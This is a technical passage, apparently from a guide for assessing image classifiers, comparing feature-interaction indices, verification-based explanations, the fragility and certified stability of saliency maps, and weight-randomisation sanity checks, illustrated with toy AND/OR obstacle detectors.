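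*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) chooses the values for every pixel and every pair of pixels that best reproduce v(S) across all sets S. It weights the sets so that the same fit without pairs would give ordinary Shapley values. The fit must be exact for the intact image and the baseline.

All three give the pair +1 for AND and −1 for OR. They come apart with three pixels. Take two further obstacle detectors, ALL THREE, which scores 1 only if three pixels are white, and ANY TWO, which scores 1 if at least two are. With every pixel white and a black baseline, the formulas give:

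| Index | ALL THREE: each pixel | ALL THREE: each pair | ANY TWO: each pixel | ANY TWO: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

The Shapley-Taylor results are identical for the two detectors, although ANY TWO still works with one dead pixel and ALL THREE does not. The same problem arose for single pixels with AND and OR. Here, the index spreads the effect of the whole trio over the pairs, and nobody can then recover it from the results. The full list of dividends distinguishes the detectors. In ALL THREE, each pair has a dividend of 0 and the trio has +1, while in ANY TWO, each pair has +1 and the trio has −2.

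The other indices also give odd results. Faith-Shap gives each pixel in ALL THREE a negative value, although turning a pixel white never lowers the score. The Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair in ANY TWO because δᵢⱼ is +1 when the third pixel is black and −1 when it is white, which averages to 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider such a result unexpected for a majority vote, which depends only on combinations.

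Tsai and colleagues respond with an example in which the Shapley-Taylor index misses both individual and pair effects. Any group drawn from eleven people earns 1 per person minus 0.2 per pair, except that a person working alone earns nothing. All eleven together earn 11 − 55 · 0.2 = 0, and the Shapley-Taylor index is 0 for every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the payment rule.

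Neither side's examples show which index is best, because each index measures something different about the same list of dividends. An assessor concerned about two pixels failing at once doesn't need to average over sets T. The other pixels keep working, so T contains all of them. δᵢⱼ is then +1 for ALL THREE and −1 for ANY TWO, and computing it takes four runs of the network.

### Groups of superpixels, patches and pairs of images

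Archipelago, the method that Tsang and colleagues propose, first detects interacting pairs and then merges them into groups. To detect a pair, it computes δᵢⱼ twice, once with all other features present and once with all of them absent. It divides each result by the product of the two features' changes, squares it and takes the average. An image with 50 superpixels has 1,225 pairs and needs about 2,550 runs. Pairs that share a superpixel then merge into one group. The reasoning is that if a larger group interacts, so does every pair within it. Finally, the group's attribution is its effect without the rest of the image:

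φ(group) = v(group) − v(none)

Squaring prevents the cancellation that hid the pairs in ANY TWO, but it also removes the sign, so AND and OR each get a detection strength of 1. In both networks, the two pixels merge into one group with an attribution of 1. An assessor therefore cannot use Archipelago to determine which detector is in the vehicle.

Tsang and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that the size of an interaction is the wrong number to show people. In a film review that contains "bad" and "awful", the interaction between the words is positive, which a reader could mistake for praise. Archipelago instead reports the negative effect of the two words together. This is reasonable if a reader wants to know what a phrase contributes, but it doesn't answer a question about failures.

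*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with MoXI, which works on patches. The version of MoXI it uses starts from an empty image and repeatedly reveals whichever patch raises the score most. Ordering all 196 patches of an image takes 19,306 runs, because each step tries every remaining patch. If each pixel is a patch, the score goes 0, 0, 1 for AND and 0, 1, 1 for OR as the pixels appear, so the sequence of scores distinguishes the two networks, although a heat map of the final selection does not. The greedy search can also pass over a pair of patches that raises the score only jointly, because it first picks any patch that raises the score even slightly alone.

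BiLRP applies to networks that judge how similar two images are. Such a network can turn each image into a list of features, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. BiLRP's central idea is to split a product of two outputs among pairs of patches by multiplying the outputs' relevance maps. Suppose that a feature has the value 2 in the first image, with relevances of 1.5 and 0.5 for two patches, and the value 3 in the second, where one patch has all the relevance. The product is 6, and the method assigns 4.5 (1.5 × 3) to one pair of patches and 1.5 (0.5 × 3) to the other. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) borrows this idea.

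The pair scores add up to the product whenever the scores in each map add up to the output it explains. Faults in the maps also carry over to the pair scores. If LRP gives a saturated feature a blank map, as the basic rule does for OR, every pair involving that feature gets a score of 0. Each pair joins a patch of one image to a patch of the other, so the scores don't show whether one pixel's effect depends on another pixel in the same image.

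### How H-Sets builds and scores its groups

H-Sets searches for groups of individual pixels rather than superpixels or patches. It first divides the image into regions using the segmentation program Segment Anything. Within a region, it starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients value and computes that pixel's row of the Hessian. It adds every pixel whose entry in that row exceeds 0.5 to the set. If the set is still below its size limit, the search continues from the new members, starting with the most strongly connected.

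A set can hold 2,000 features for photographs from ImageNet and 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The program stops after five sets. The search is biased toward staying within a region, which keeps the sets compact. Mehrotra and colleagues found that smoothing the ReLUs with SoftPlus produced noisy patterns of interaction, so they use a different function.

A second step gives each set a score. For a subset T of the set, let u be the direction, of length 1, that changes only the pixels in T from their baseline values towards their values in the image. The program computes

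D(T) = ∫₀¹ |∇S(x′ + α(x − x′)) · u| dα

which is the average steepness of the class score in that direction, ignoring its sign. It then adds up D(T) for 50 to 100 randomly chosen subsets.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the maps with ROAD, a faithfulness test that measures how much a classifier deteriorates as a program replaces the highest-ranked pixels. They used 1,000 correctly classified images, and higher scores are better. They also tested DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, which looks for no interactions between pixels:

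| Images | Network | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | DeepLIFT | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| CUB | VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
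| CUB | ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| CUB | DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB | MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

H-Sets beat Integrated Gradients on all eight combinations, but only by 0.02 to 0.05 on the bird photographs. DeepLIFT beat H-Sets on two of the four ImageNet networks. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet photograph, while Integrated Gradients took a quarter of a second or less.

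Part of its success comes from using Integrated Gradients to choose the starting pixels. When Mehrotra and colleagues started from random pixels in the same regions, the DenseNet score on the bird photographs fell from 0.65 to 0.52. On three of the four bird classifiers, random starts did worse than plain Integrated Gradients.

The Hessian threshold mattered much less. On one ImageNet network, the score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold varied from 0.1 to 0.8. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but we would also expect it if the scores depended little on which interactions the method included. On the same network, sets of 250 features scored 0.42 and sets of 2,000 scored 0.37.

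ROAD can show that the highlighted pixels matter, but a set of 2,000 pixels that each had a large main effect and never interacted could score just as well. To show that H-Sets finds real interactions, researchers would have to test it on networks whose interactions they already know, as Janizek and colleagues did with their simulated data. The closest test in the H-Sets paper used a digit classifier trained on images with a planted patch that predicted the answer. H-Sets highlighted the patch, which shows that the segmentation program does not force the map onto the digit, but the test doesn't show which pixels within the patch worked together.

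### What the H-Sets scores lose

H-Sets loses the sign of interactions in both steps. A pair joins a set only if its Hessian entry is above +0.5, which excludes negative entries however large their magnitude. For an OR of two pixels, the entry is always negative or zero, so H-Sets would never group them. Either pixel in an OR can replace the other, and pixels like these make a detector tolerant of a fault.

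It would also miss AND at (1, 1). With the smoothing strength of 0.001 that the paper uses in its plots, AND's entry there is about 0.001. The entry exceeds 0.5 only if the input to the ReLU is within about 0.12 of zero. A large network has many ReLUs, and for any image some will have inputs that close to zero, but the search is more likely to find interactions near a switching point than equally strong ones farther away.

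Suppose the two pixels had ended up in a set anyway. In both the AND and OR networks, D is 0.5 for each pixel and 0.71 for both together, so adding up all the subsets gives 1.71. The absolute value doesn't cause this tie, because no slope along the path is negative. It is a bigger problem in other networks. Pixel 2 in Batra's image, the strongest evidence against a cat, would count as much as equally strong evidence for one.

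Mehrotra and colleagues define the Harsanyi dividend correctly, with its alternating signs, but the sum they describe as a sampled estimate of it adds every subset with a plus sign. Taking more samples therefore makes the sum larger without bringing it closer to the dividend. Even with the right signs, the formula would give 0.71 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.29 for both networks, because it would still use average steepness instead of the scores of partly blacked-out images. They also state that the scores of all sets add up to no more than the difference in class score between image and baseline, but for AND the scores add up to 1.71 and the difference is 1.

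A random subset of a 2,000-feature set nearly always contains between 900 and 1,100 features, so the sampled sum almost never includes single pixels or pairs. The score mostly reflects how steeply the class score rises when about half the set changes at once. The ROAD results suggest that this is a useful measure of a region's importance, but it does not measure interaction, so a bright set is not evidence that its pixels act together.

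### Choosing among a billion pairs

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, which form about 1.26 billion pairs and 21 trillion groups of three. Measuring every pair's interaction by removing pixels takes about one network run per pair, or roughly 15 days for one photograph at 1,000 images per second. Five sets of 2,000 pixels contain at most ten million pairs, less than 1% of all pairs in the image, and H-Sets computes the Hessian entries for only some of those pairs.

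Every picture of interactions therefore shows only some of them. Archipelago works with superpixels, so it cannot show interactions between pixels in the same superpixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues first used an attribution method to pick a few influential features, then computed interactions among those. This would miss pixels whose main effect and share of the interaction cancel out. A developer who shows such a picture should state how many groups the method examined and the rule for choosing the ones shown.

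A table of pixel pairs must be reduced to one number per pixel before it can be shown as a heat map. Bley and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first keeps only the main effects, which gives (0, 0) for AND and (1, 1) for OR. The second also gives each pixel half of every interaction it takes part in, which gives (0.5, 0.5) for both, so the heat map again can't distinguish AND from OR. Drawing the interactions as lines between pixels, coloured by sign, avoids this problem but is practical only for a handful of pairs.

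An assessor checking for one particular failure doesn't need the whole table. Suppose that dirt on the lens could cover either or both headlights of an oncoming car. Four runs are enough: one with both headlights visible, two with a different headlight covered each time, and one with both covered. If the scores are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the interaction is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.7, and the network can still detect the car from either headlight alone. If they are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the interaction is +0.7, and dirt over just one headlight could make the network miss the car.

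## Testing what small changes to the image do

Camera noise, compression and slight changes in lighting alter almost every pixel of an image a little. An assessor can measure how much such a change affects the network's output and the relevance map, since it may leave the output score the same but produce a different map. Changes in the output matter directly to safety, while changes in the map matter when a developer offers it as evidence, because the next camera frame may produce a different one.

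### Estimating how far the score can move

The gradient gives a quick estimate. If each input i changes by a small amount δᵢ, then

S(x + δ) − S(x) ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Suppose that no input may change by more than e. The sum is largest when every input moves by the full e in the direction that raises the score:

largest change ≈ e · Σᵢ |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the score's mean absolute slope across these inputs is 0.001 and each input can shift by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, the score can change by about 150,528 × 0.001 / 255 = 0.59. A single input can change it by only about 0.000004, so no pixel stands out in the heat map.

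Random noise would not reveal this. If all the slopes have the same size, shifts of 1/255 in random directions mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 0.0015, nearly 400 times less than the worst case of 0.59. Whether a change of 0.59 is dangerous depends on how far the top class's score is above the next class's. The next class's score changes too, so the assessor should use the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

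The formula is only an estimate because the slopes themselves change as the image changes. For the AND and OR networks at (1, 1), the slopes are (1, 1) and (0, 0), which gives these lowest scores:

| Each pixel may fall to | AND, estimated | AND, true | OR, estimated | OR, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The estimate is too pessimistic for AND and too optimistic for OR. It can also fail for tiny changes. AND's slopes are 0 at (0.499, 0.499), so the estimated change is 0, but brightening both pixels by 0.01 raises the score from 0 to 0.018.

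### From an estimate to a bound

A bound has to hold for every image in the allowed range, and there are infinitely many. Interval arithmetic covers them all in one pass by replacing each number in the network with a range. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the program uses the lowest values of inputs with positive weights and the highest values of inputs with negative weights. It does the opposite to find the highest value. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the program applies it to both ends of the range.

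When both pixels are in [0.9, 1], the input to AND's ReLU is in [0.8, 1], so AND's score is at least 0.8. The input to OR's ReLU is in [−1, −0.8], so the ReLU outputs 0 and OR's score stays at 1.

The same arithmetic applies to a faulty pixel that may take any value in [0, 1]. If the other pixel stays at 1, OR's score stays at 1, while AND's can fall to 0. This covers more cases than the dead-pixel test, because the faulty pixel may stick at any shade of grey.

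Interval bounds are always valid but often too wide. For example, the other wiring of OR computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). When both pixels are in [0.9, 1], the first unit lies in [1.8, 2] and the second in [0.8, 1], so interval arithmetic puts the score in [0.8, 1.2], although it is always 1. The lower bound of 0.8 comes from using the darkest image for the first unit and the brightest for the second, but both units always receive the same image.

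Tighter methods express each unit's value as a formula in terms of the pixels. Here both ReLUs stay on throughout the range, so the program subtracts x₁ + x₂ − 1 from x₁ + x₂ and gets exactly 1. If a ReLU can switch within the range, the program either encloses it between two straight lines, which loses some precision, or treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. Thirty such units can produce about a billion combinations. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) notes that checking such networks exactly is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

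### Maps built from bounds

EVA, from Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, turns such bounds into a relevance map. For a given range of changes, it computes what Fel and colleagues call the adversarial overlap:

O = (highest possible score of any other class) − (lowest possible score of the predicted class)

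If O is 0 or less, no allowed change can alter the predicted class. EVA computes O with every pixel free to change, then again with a group of pixels held at their original values, and takes the drop in O as the group's relevance.

VeriX, by Wu and colleagues, sorts the pixels into two sets instead of scoring them. Holding one set, the explanation, fixed guarantees that the prediction stays the same however the other pixels change within the allowed range. The program starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them from least to most sensitive. For each pixel, a solver checks whether the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same when that pixel and all those already freed can change. If so, the pixel is freed. If not, it stays in the explanation, and the solver supplies an altered image that changes the prediction.

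To apply both methods to the obstacle detectors, suppose that each reports an obstacle when its score exceeds 0.5. "No obstacle" then acts as a rival class with a constant score of 0.5. At (1, 1), with pixels limited to values from 0 to 1, the results are:

| Allowed change per pixel | EVA, AND | EVA, OR | VeriX keeps, AND | VeriX keeps, OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0) | No pixels | No pixels |
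| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | Both pixels | One pixel |

With the larger range, EVA's maps are the reverse of those from occluding one pixel at a time. EVA measures how much holding a pixel steady protects the decision. Holding one pixel steady doesn't protect AND, because changing the other can still turn the warning off, but it protects OR completely. A reader who mistook EVA's bright pixels for weak points would be wrong about both detectors.

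VeriX gives the assessor a more direct answer, since it keeps both pixels for AND and only one for OR. The order of the checks determines which pixel it keeps for OR, and an explanation containing the other pixel would also be valid. VeriX guarantees that no pixel can be dropped from its set, but a different valid set may be smaller.

### What the proofs cover

A proof that O is 0 or less is a guarantee about the output. EVA's relevance values are weaker, because each is the difference between two upper bounds, and the bounds may overshoot by different amounts. With a range of 0.1 and plain interval arithmetic, the bounds are so loose that the other wiring of OR, which tolerates the change, gets the same map, (0.1, 0.1), as AND, which doesn't.

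Tighter bounds gave better maps in most of Fel and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits. They compared the methods by how well the relevance of random groups of pixels matched the drop in score when those pixels were replaced:

| Way of computing the bounds | Average bound on O | Match with score drops |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4.58 | 0.222 |
| Straight-line bounds, carried forwards | 2.66 | 0.209 |
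| Straight-line bounds, carried backwards | 2.36 | 0.274 |
| All three combined | 1.55 | 0.428 |

Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds mean higher scores, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats this. The second row is an exception, with much tighter bounds than the first row but a slightly lower score. A version of EVA that randomly sampled changes instead of bounding them was also competitive. It scored 0.378 on the digits and beat the original on small colour photographs, with 0.397 against 0.352. However, it took 11 to 15 times as long and provided no guarantee.

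VeriX's proofs hold only if the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values. Wu and colleagues applied the method to a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, allowing the other pixels to change by 5%. They suggest that the estimate would therefore hold up under modest changes, such as differences in brightness due to weather. But weather also changes the brightness of the pixels that the proof holds fixed. To cover a change in brightness, the solver would have to let every pixel vary at once, which would leave no pixels in the explanation.

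VeriX keeps some surprising pixels. In the taxiway images, these include the bottom middle of the picture even where no line is visible, because the network's output depends on the centreline being absent there. The explanation of a handwritten 2 also includes black background pixels, which would turn the digit into a 0 or a 3 if they became white.

### How large a network the proofs can handle

EVA's full guarantee applied to small networks. The digit classifier had five layers with 256, 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, and the classifier for small colour photographs had three convolutional layers and was right 75% of the time. The tightest combination of bounds was feasible only for the digit classifier. For VGG-16, Fel and colleagues sampled altered photographs, recorded the range of activity in the second-to-last layer and computed bounds only from there to the output. This version has no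 guarantee because a sample can miss the extremes.

VeriX's exact proofs covered even smaller networks. The digit classifier had two hidden layers of ten neurons each and an accuracy of 92%. With changes of up to 5% allowed, its explanations kept an average of 181 of the 784 pixels and took about three minutes each. For a small convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, Wu and colleagues allowed changes of only 0.5%. The explanations kept 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 14 minutes. Explanations for a slightly different convolutional network took 3.6 hours per sign with changes of up to 3%.

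Looser proofs can handle larger networks. Wu and colleagues replaced the exact solver with a program that computes bounds without splitting the ReLUs into cases, and applied it to a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs. An explanation took 2.4 hours, or 8.5 seconds per pixel. The guarantee still holds, but the explanations are larger because the program keeps every pixel it can't prove unnecessary. On the small digit network, they grew from 181 pixels to 331. The checks must run one after another because each depends on which pixels are already free. At 8.5 seconds per pixel, explaining a photograph of 50,176 pixels would take five days.

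Verification tools were improving quickly when Wu and colleagues wrote, and they expected VeriX to benefit, so these figures understate what is possible now. But *Sparks of Explainability* reported in 2025 that only the digit network could use EVA's tightest bounds. Most recent guarantees for ImageNet-sized networks instead use random sampling and hold with high probability. Formal proofs can still support certification if the component is small, as the taxiing network was.

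### Small changes that redraw the map

The map can be much less stable than the prediction. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They computed maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, then randomly added 8 to or subtracted 8 from every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. For all three methods, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most relevant pixels remained in the top 1,000.

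The visible effect on a heat map is smaller than this result suggests. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes left the overall shape of the maps much the same and mainly affected small pockets of pixels. Deliberately chosen changes of the same size had a larger effect. In one case, the network still labeled a photograph of a trailer truck correctly, but the map's bright area moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the method least affected by such changes.

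Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that small changes to an image can make its heat map look like almost anything. They tested six methods on VGG-16, including LRP and Integrated Gradients, with 100 photographs for each. Barely visible changes to a photograph of a dog gave it the heat map of a photograph of a cat. Every image kept its predicted class, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001, so a person checking the picture, the label and the confidence would see nothing wrong. The result also held for three other networks.

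In these experiments, someone chose the image changes to alter the map, so the results are most relevant when the party that supplies the images also benefits from a reassuring map. Ghorbani and colleagues' tests with random changes are a better guide to ordinary camera noise, and their results suggest reading a map by region rather than by pixel.

### Why the map moves when the score does not

A third tiny network, BRIGHTER, shows how this happens. Its score is the value of the brighter pixel, which a ReLU can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The images (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) look identical and both score 0.51, but some of their maps are opposites:

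| Method | Map at (0.51, 0.50) | Map at (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (0.51, 0) | (0, 0.51) |
| SmoothGrad, 20% noise, many copies | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) |
| Shapley values, black baseline | (0.26, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.26) |

The images that score 0.51 form two edges of a square. The gradient always points at right angles to the edge, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes direction, and a ReLU network has all of its curvature at such corners.

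For a smooth network, the change in the gradient is approximately the Hessian multiplied by the change in the image. A linear classifier has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient map never moves. Ghorbani and colleagues use a single smooth unit, S = g(w · x), to show why large images are more vulnerable. If each input may change by e, each slope can change by a proportion of up to about

e · Σᵢ |wᵢ| · |g″ / g′|

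where g′ and g″ are the first and second derivatives of g. This contains the same kind of sum as the estimate for the score. If w has length 1 and is spread evenly over n inputs, the sum is √n, which is 28 for a digit of 784 pixels and 388 for a photograph with 150,528 inputs. In line with this, the maps of small CIFAR-10 images were more stable than those of ImageNet photographs.

In this one-unit example, every slope changes by the same proportion, so the map gets brighter or dimmer but keeps its pattern. The pattern can change only if the network has several units that respond to different pixels. In such networks, the image changes that most affect the map can also differ from those that most affect the score.

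Dombrowski and colleagues turn the idea of curvature into a bound. They replace each ReLU with the smooth SoftPlus function, whose sharpness is b, and scale the gradient to length 1. For two images p and q with the same score, the distance between their maps is at most

b · C · d(p, q)

where C depends on the network's weights and d is the length of the shortest route from p to q through images with that score. Two images can look alike and still be far apart by this route, in which case the bound allows very different maps. As b grows, SoftPlus approaches the ReLU and the bound grows without limit, so it promises nothing for the original network.

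### What smoothing fixes

The bound also suggests a remedy: compute the map with a small b and leave the deployed network unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a b of about 1 works well and recovers the original map from a manipulated image. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies, had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes. Dombrowski and colleagues also prove that the two techniques are nearly equivalent for a single unit. Both can still fail against changes designed with the smoothing in mind, but they resist such changes much better than the plain gradient does.

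A smoothed map describes a smoothed version of the network. For BRIGHTER with b = 1, the map is (0.50, 0.50) for both images, which is stable but does not show that only one pixel controls the score at a time. A method could also be perfectly stable by giving every image the same map. A developer who reports a stable map must still show that it accurately describes the network.

Training can make the deployed network itself smoother. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found that larger learning rates (bigger steps during training) lead to steadier gradient maps with almost no extra computation. Methods that penalise curvature directly made training about four times slower. Their proof relies on idealised assumptions about training, but they saw the effect in a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

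Attention maps often didn't show the same gain. Larger learning rates let a transformer concentrate its attention on fewer patches, and a small change to the image can then move a large share of the attention at once. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the softmax with a form of attention whose weights don't have to sum to 1, the attention maps became steadier too.

### A change of encoding that smoothing does not fix

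Some maps change even when the picture and the network's behaviour stay the same. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier on images with black as 0 and white as 1. As in the geoscience comparison, they then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases in a copy of the network to cancel the shift. The two networks give the same output for every digit, and both are 98.3% accurate.

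In the new encoding, AND becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) and the white image becomes (0, 0). The maps of the white image are:

| Method | Black = 0, white = 1 | Black = −1, white = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| LRP, basic rule | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

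Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern with their digit images. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged, because the behaviour here is caused by an all-zero baseline rather than curvature.

A black baseline doesn't always keep irrelevant patterns out of an Integrated Gradients map. Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to every image and adjusted the network's biases to cancel its effect, but the pattern still appeared in the maps with every baseline they tried. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would have removed it from the maps, since the method depends only on the difference between image and baseline. An assessor should ask how the developer scaled the pixel values and whether the baseline went through the same steps.

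### Whether the map or the network is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that an unstable map can still be correct. BRIGHTER's gradient maps are opposites because the network responds to a different pixel in each image. The instability is then in the network itself, and an assessor may want to know about it.

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual tests for largely ignoring differences in the network's outputs. A test may treat two images as similar because their pixels are close, even if the network scores them differently. Good maps of the two images should then differ, but the test would count the difference against them. The paper proposes a new definition of similar inputs and a new measure, intended to expose the weaknesses of the attribution method rather than those of the network. Comparing outputs can't settle every case, because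 the two images in BRIGHTER have the same score and their differing gradient maps are both correct.

### What the stability guarantees promise

Most reports of stability are based on only a few random changes to the image. *FRInGe* (2026), for example, makes ten noisy copies of an image, changing each pixel by up to 0.02. It reports the largest ratio of change in the map to change in the image, and states that this is not a worst-case bound. If 5% of such random changes would greatly change the map, ten copies would include none of them about 60% of the time.

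Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee for each pixel. The program adds random noise to the image many times and computes a map for every copy. In each map, it marks the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. If a pixel gets the same mark in more than a share τ of the copies, the program certifies that mark. Otherwise it abstains. The certified marks then stay the same for any change to the image whose length is below

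R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all inputs. For example, R is 0.21 when σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.8.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) points out that the underlying technique, randomized smoothing, works with networks of any size. Anani and colleagues could therefore test 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-152 and a vision transformer. They found that LRP and RISE offered the best balance of stability, location and faithfulness. For BRIGHTER, the program would abstain on both pixels, because with 20% noise each pixel is the more relevant one in about half of the copies.

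The certificate in a "certified explanation" covers only the marks that win the vote among noisy copies of the image, not the original map. It holds with high probability, not certainty, because the program can only sample the noise. It does not cover the prediction, which may change within the same radius.

The certified radius of 0.21 is also small compared with ordinary image noise. On the 0–255 scale, a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel value by 255 or 1,000 values by 8 each. Shifting all 150,528 values in a photograph by 1 has a length of 1.5, and the random changes of 8 that Ghorbani and colleagues used would have a length of 12, so the certificate covers neither.

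Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use "stability" in a different sense in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They keep the most relevant quarter of an image's patches, mask the rest and record the prediction. They then reveal up to r more patches at random and measure how often the prediction stays the same. In one photograph, the network recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches LIME selected, but its answer changed to "coral reef" when three more were revealed. The guarantee therefore applies to the prediction on partly masked images, while the map stays fixed.

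The number of random trials determines the strength of the guarantee. Estimating the rate to within ε with a confidence of 1 − δ takes ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) trials, or 150 for an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence. Jin and colleagues also certify "hard stability", which means that no addition of up to r patches changes the prediction. This guarantee is weaker than its name implies, because if 22 trials in a row leave the prediction unchanged, they can say with 90% confidence only that at most 10% of additions would change it.

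Most of the trials also make large additions. An image of 196 patches has 147 left after the selection, and there are far more ways to add ten of them than to add three. With r = 10, about 93% of the trials add exactly ten patches, so a problem that appears only when three are added could go unnoticed. An assessor should ask for results at several values of r.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, LIME and SHAP selected more stable sets of patches than the gradient-based methods did, and all of them beat random selection. An earlier technique, MuS, guarantees hard stability, but only for a smoothed classifier that averages its predictions over randomly masked images. If each mask keeps a quarter of the patches, MuS can certify stability for at most two added patches, and the smoothed classifier is less accurate than the original.

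This kind of stability does distinguish the two obstacle detectors. Suppose a map selects only pixel 1 of the white image, and the program blacks out pixel 2. OR reports an obstacle whether pixel 2 is black or white, but AND reports one only when pixel 2 is white, so pixel 1 alone is not enough to explain AND's warning.

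## Checking whether a map is true to the network

A map can stay steady from one camera frame to the next and still misdescribe the network. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the network's output depends on, rather than what looks plausible to a person. It is hard to measure because nobody normally knows what the output depends on. An assessor can still run several indirect checks, and it makes sense to start with the one that can rule out a useless method with the least effort.

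### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the map after each step. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change. They compared the maps mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

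The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed. It is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to 0 at every ReLU on the way back, and its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any network. An outline of a bird would be the same for every network, even though it looks like a good explanation of the label "bird".

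Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when only magnitudes were compared. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

This can happen with Batra's four-pixel image. Suppose we replace each dog weight with +1 or −1 at random. Gradient times input then gives 56, 231, 24 and 2 with random signs. The magnitudes are in the same order as the trained classifier's 84.0, 300.3, 50.4 and 0, so their rank correlation is 1. The order comes from pixel brightness, and a heat map without signs would hide that the weights are random.

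### Why a good map can fail and noise can pass

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the weight-randomisation test can contradict tests that alter the image. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP rules did poorly on the randomisation test, but they matched the effect of blurring parts of the image clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did.

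One reason is that noisy maps score well on the test. If a method produced random speckle, its maps before and after randomisation would be uncorrelated, which counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps of ReLU networks partly resemble noise, which improves their scores.

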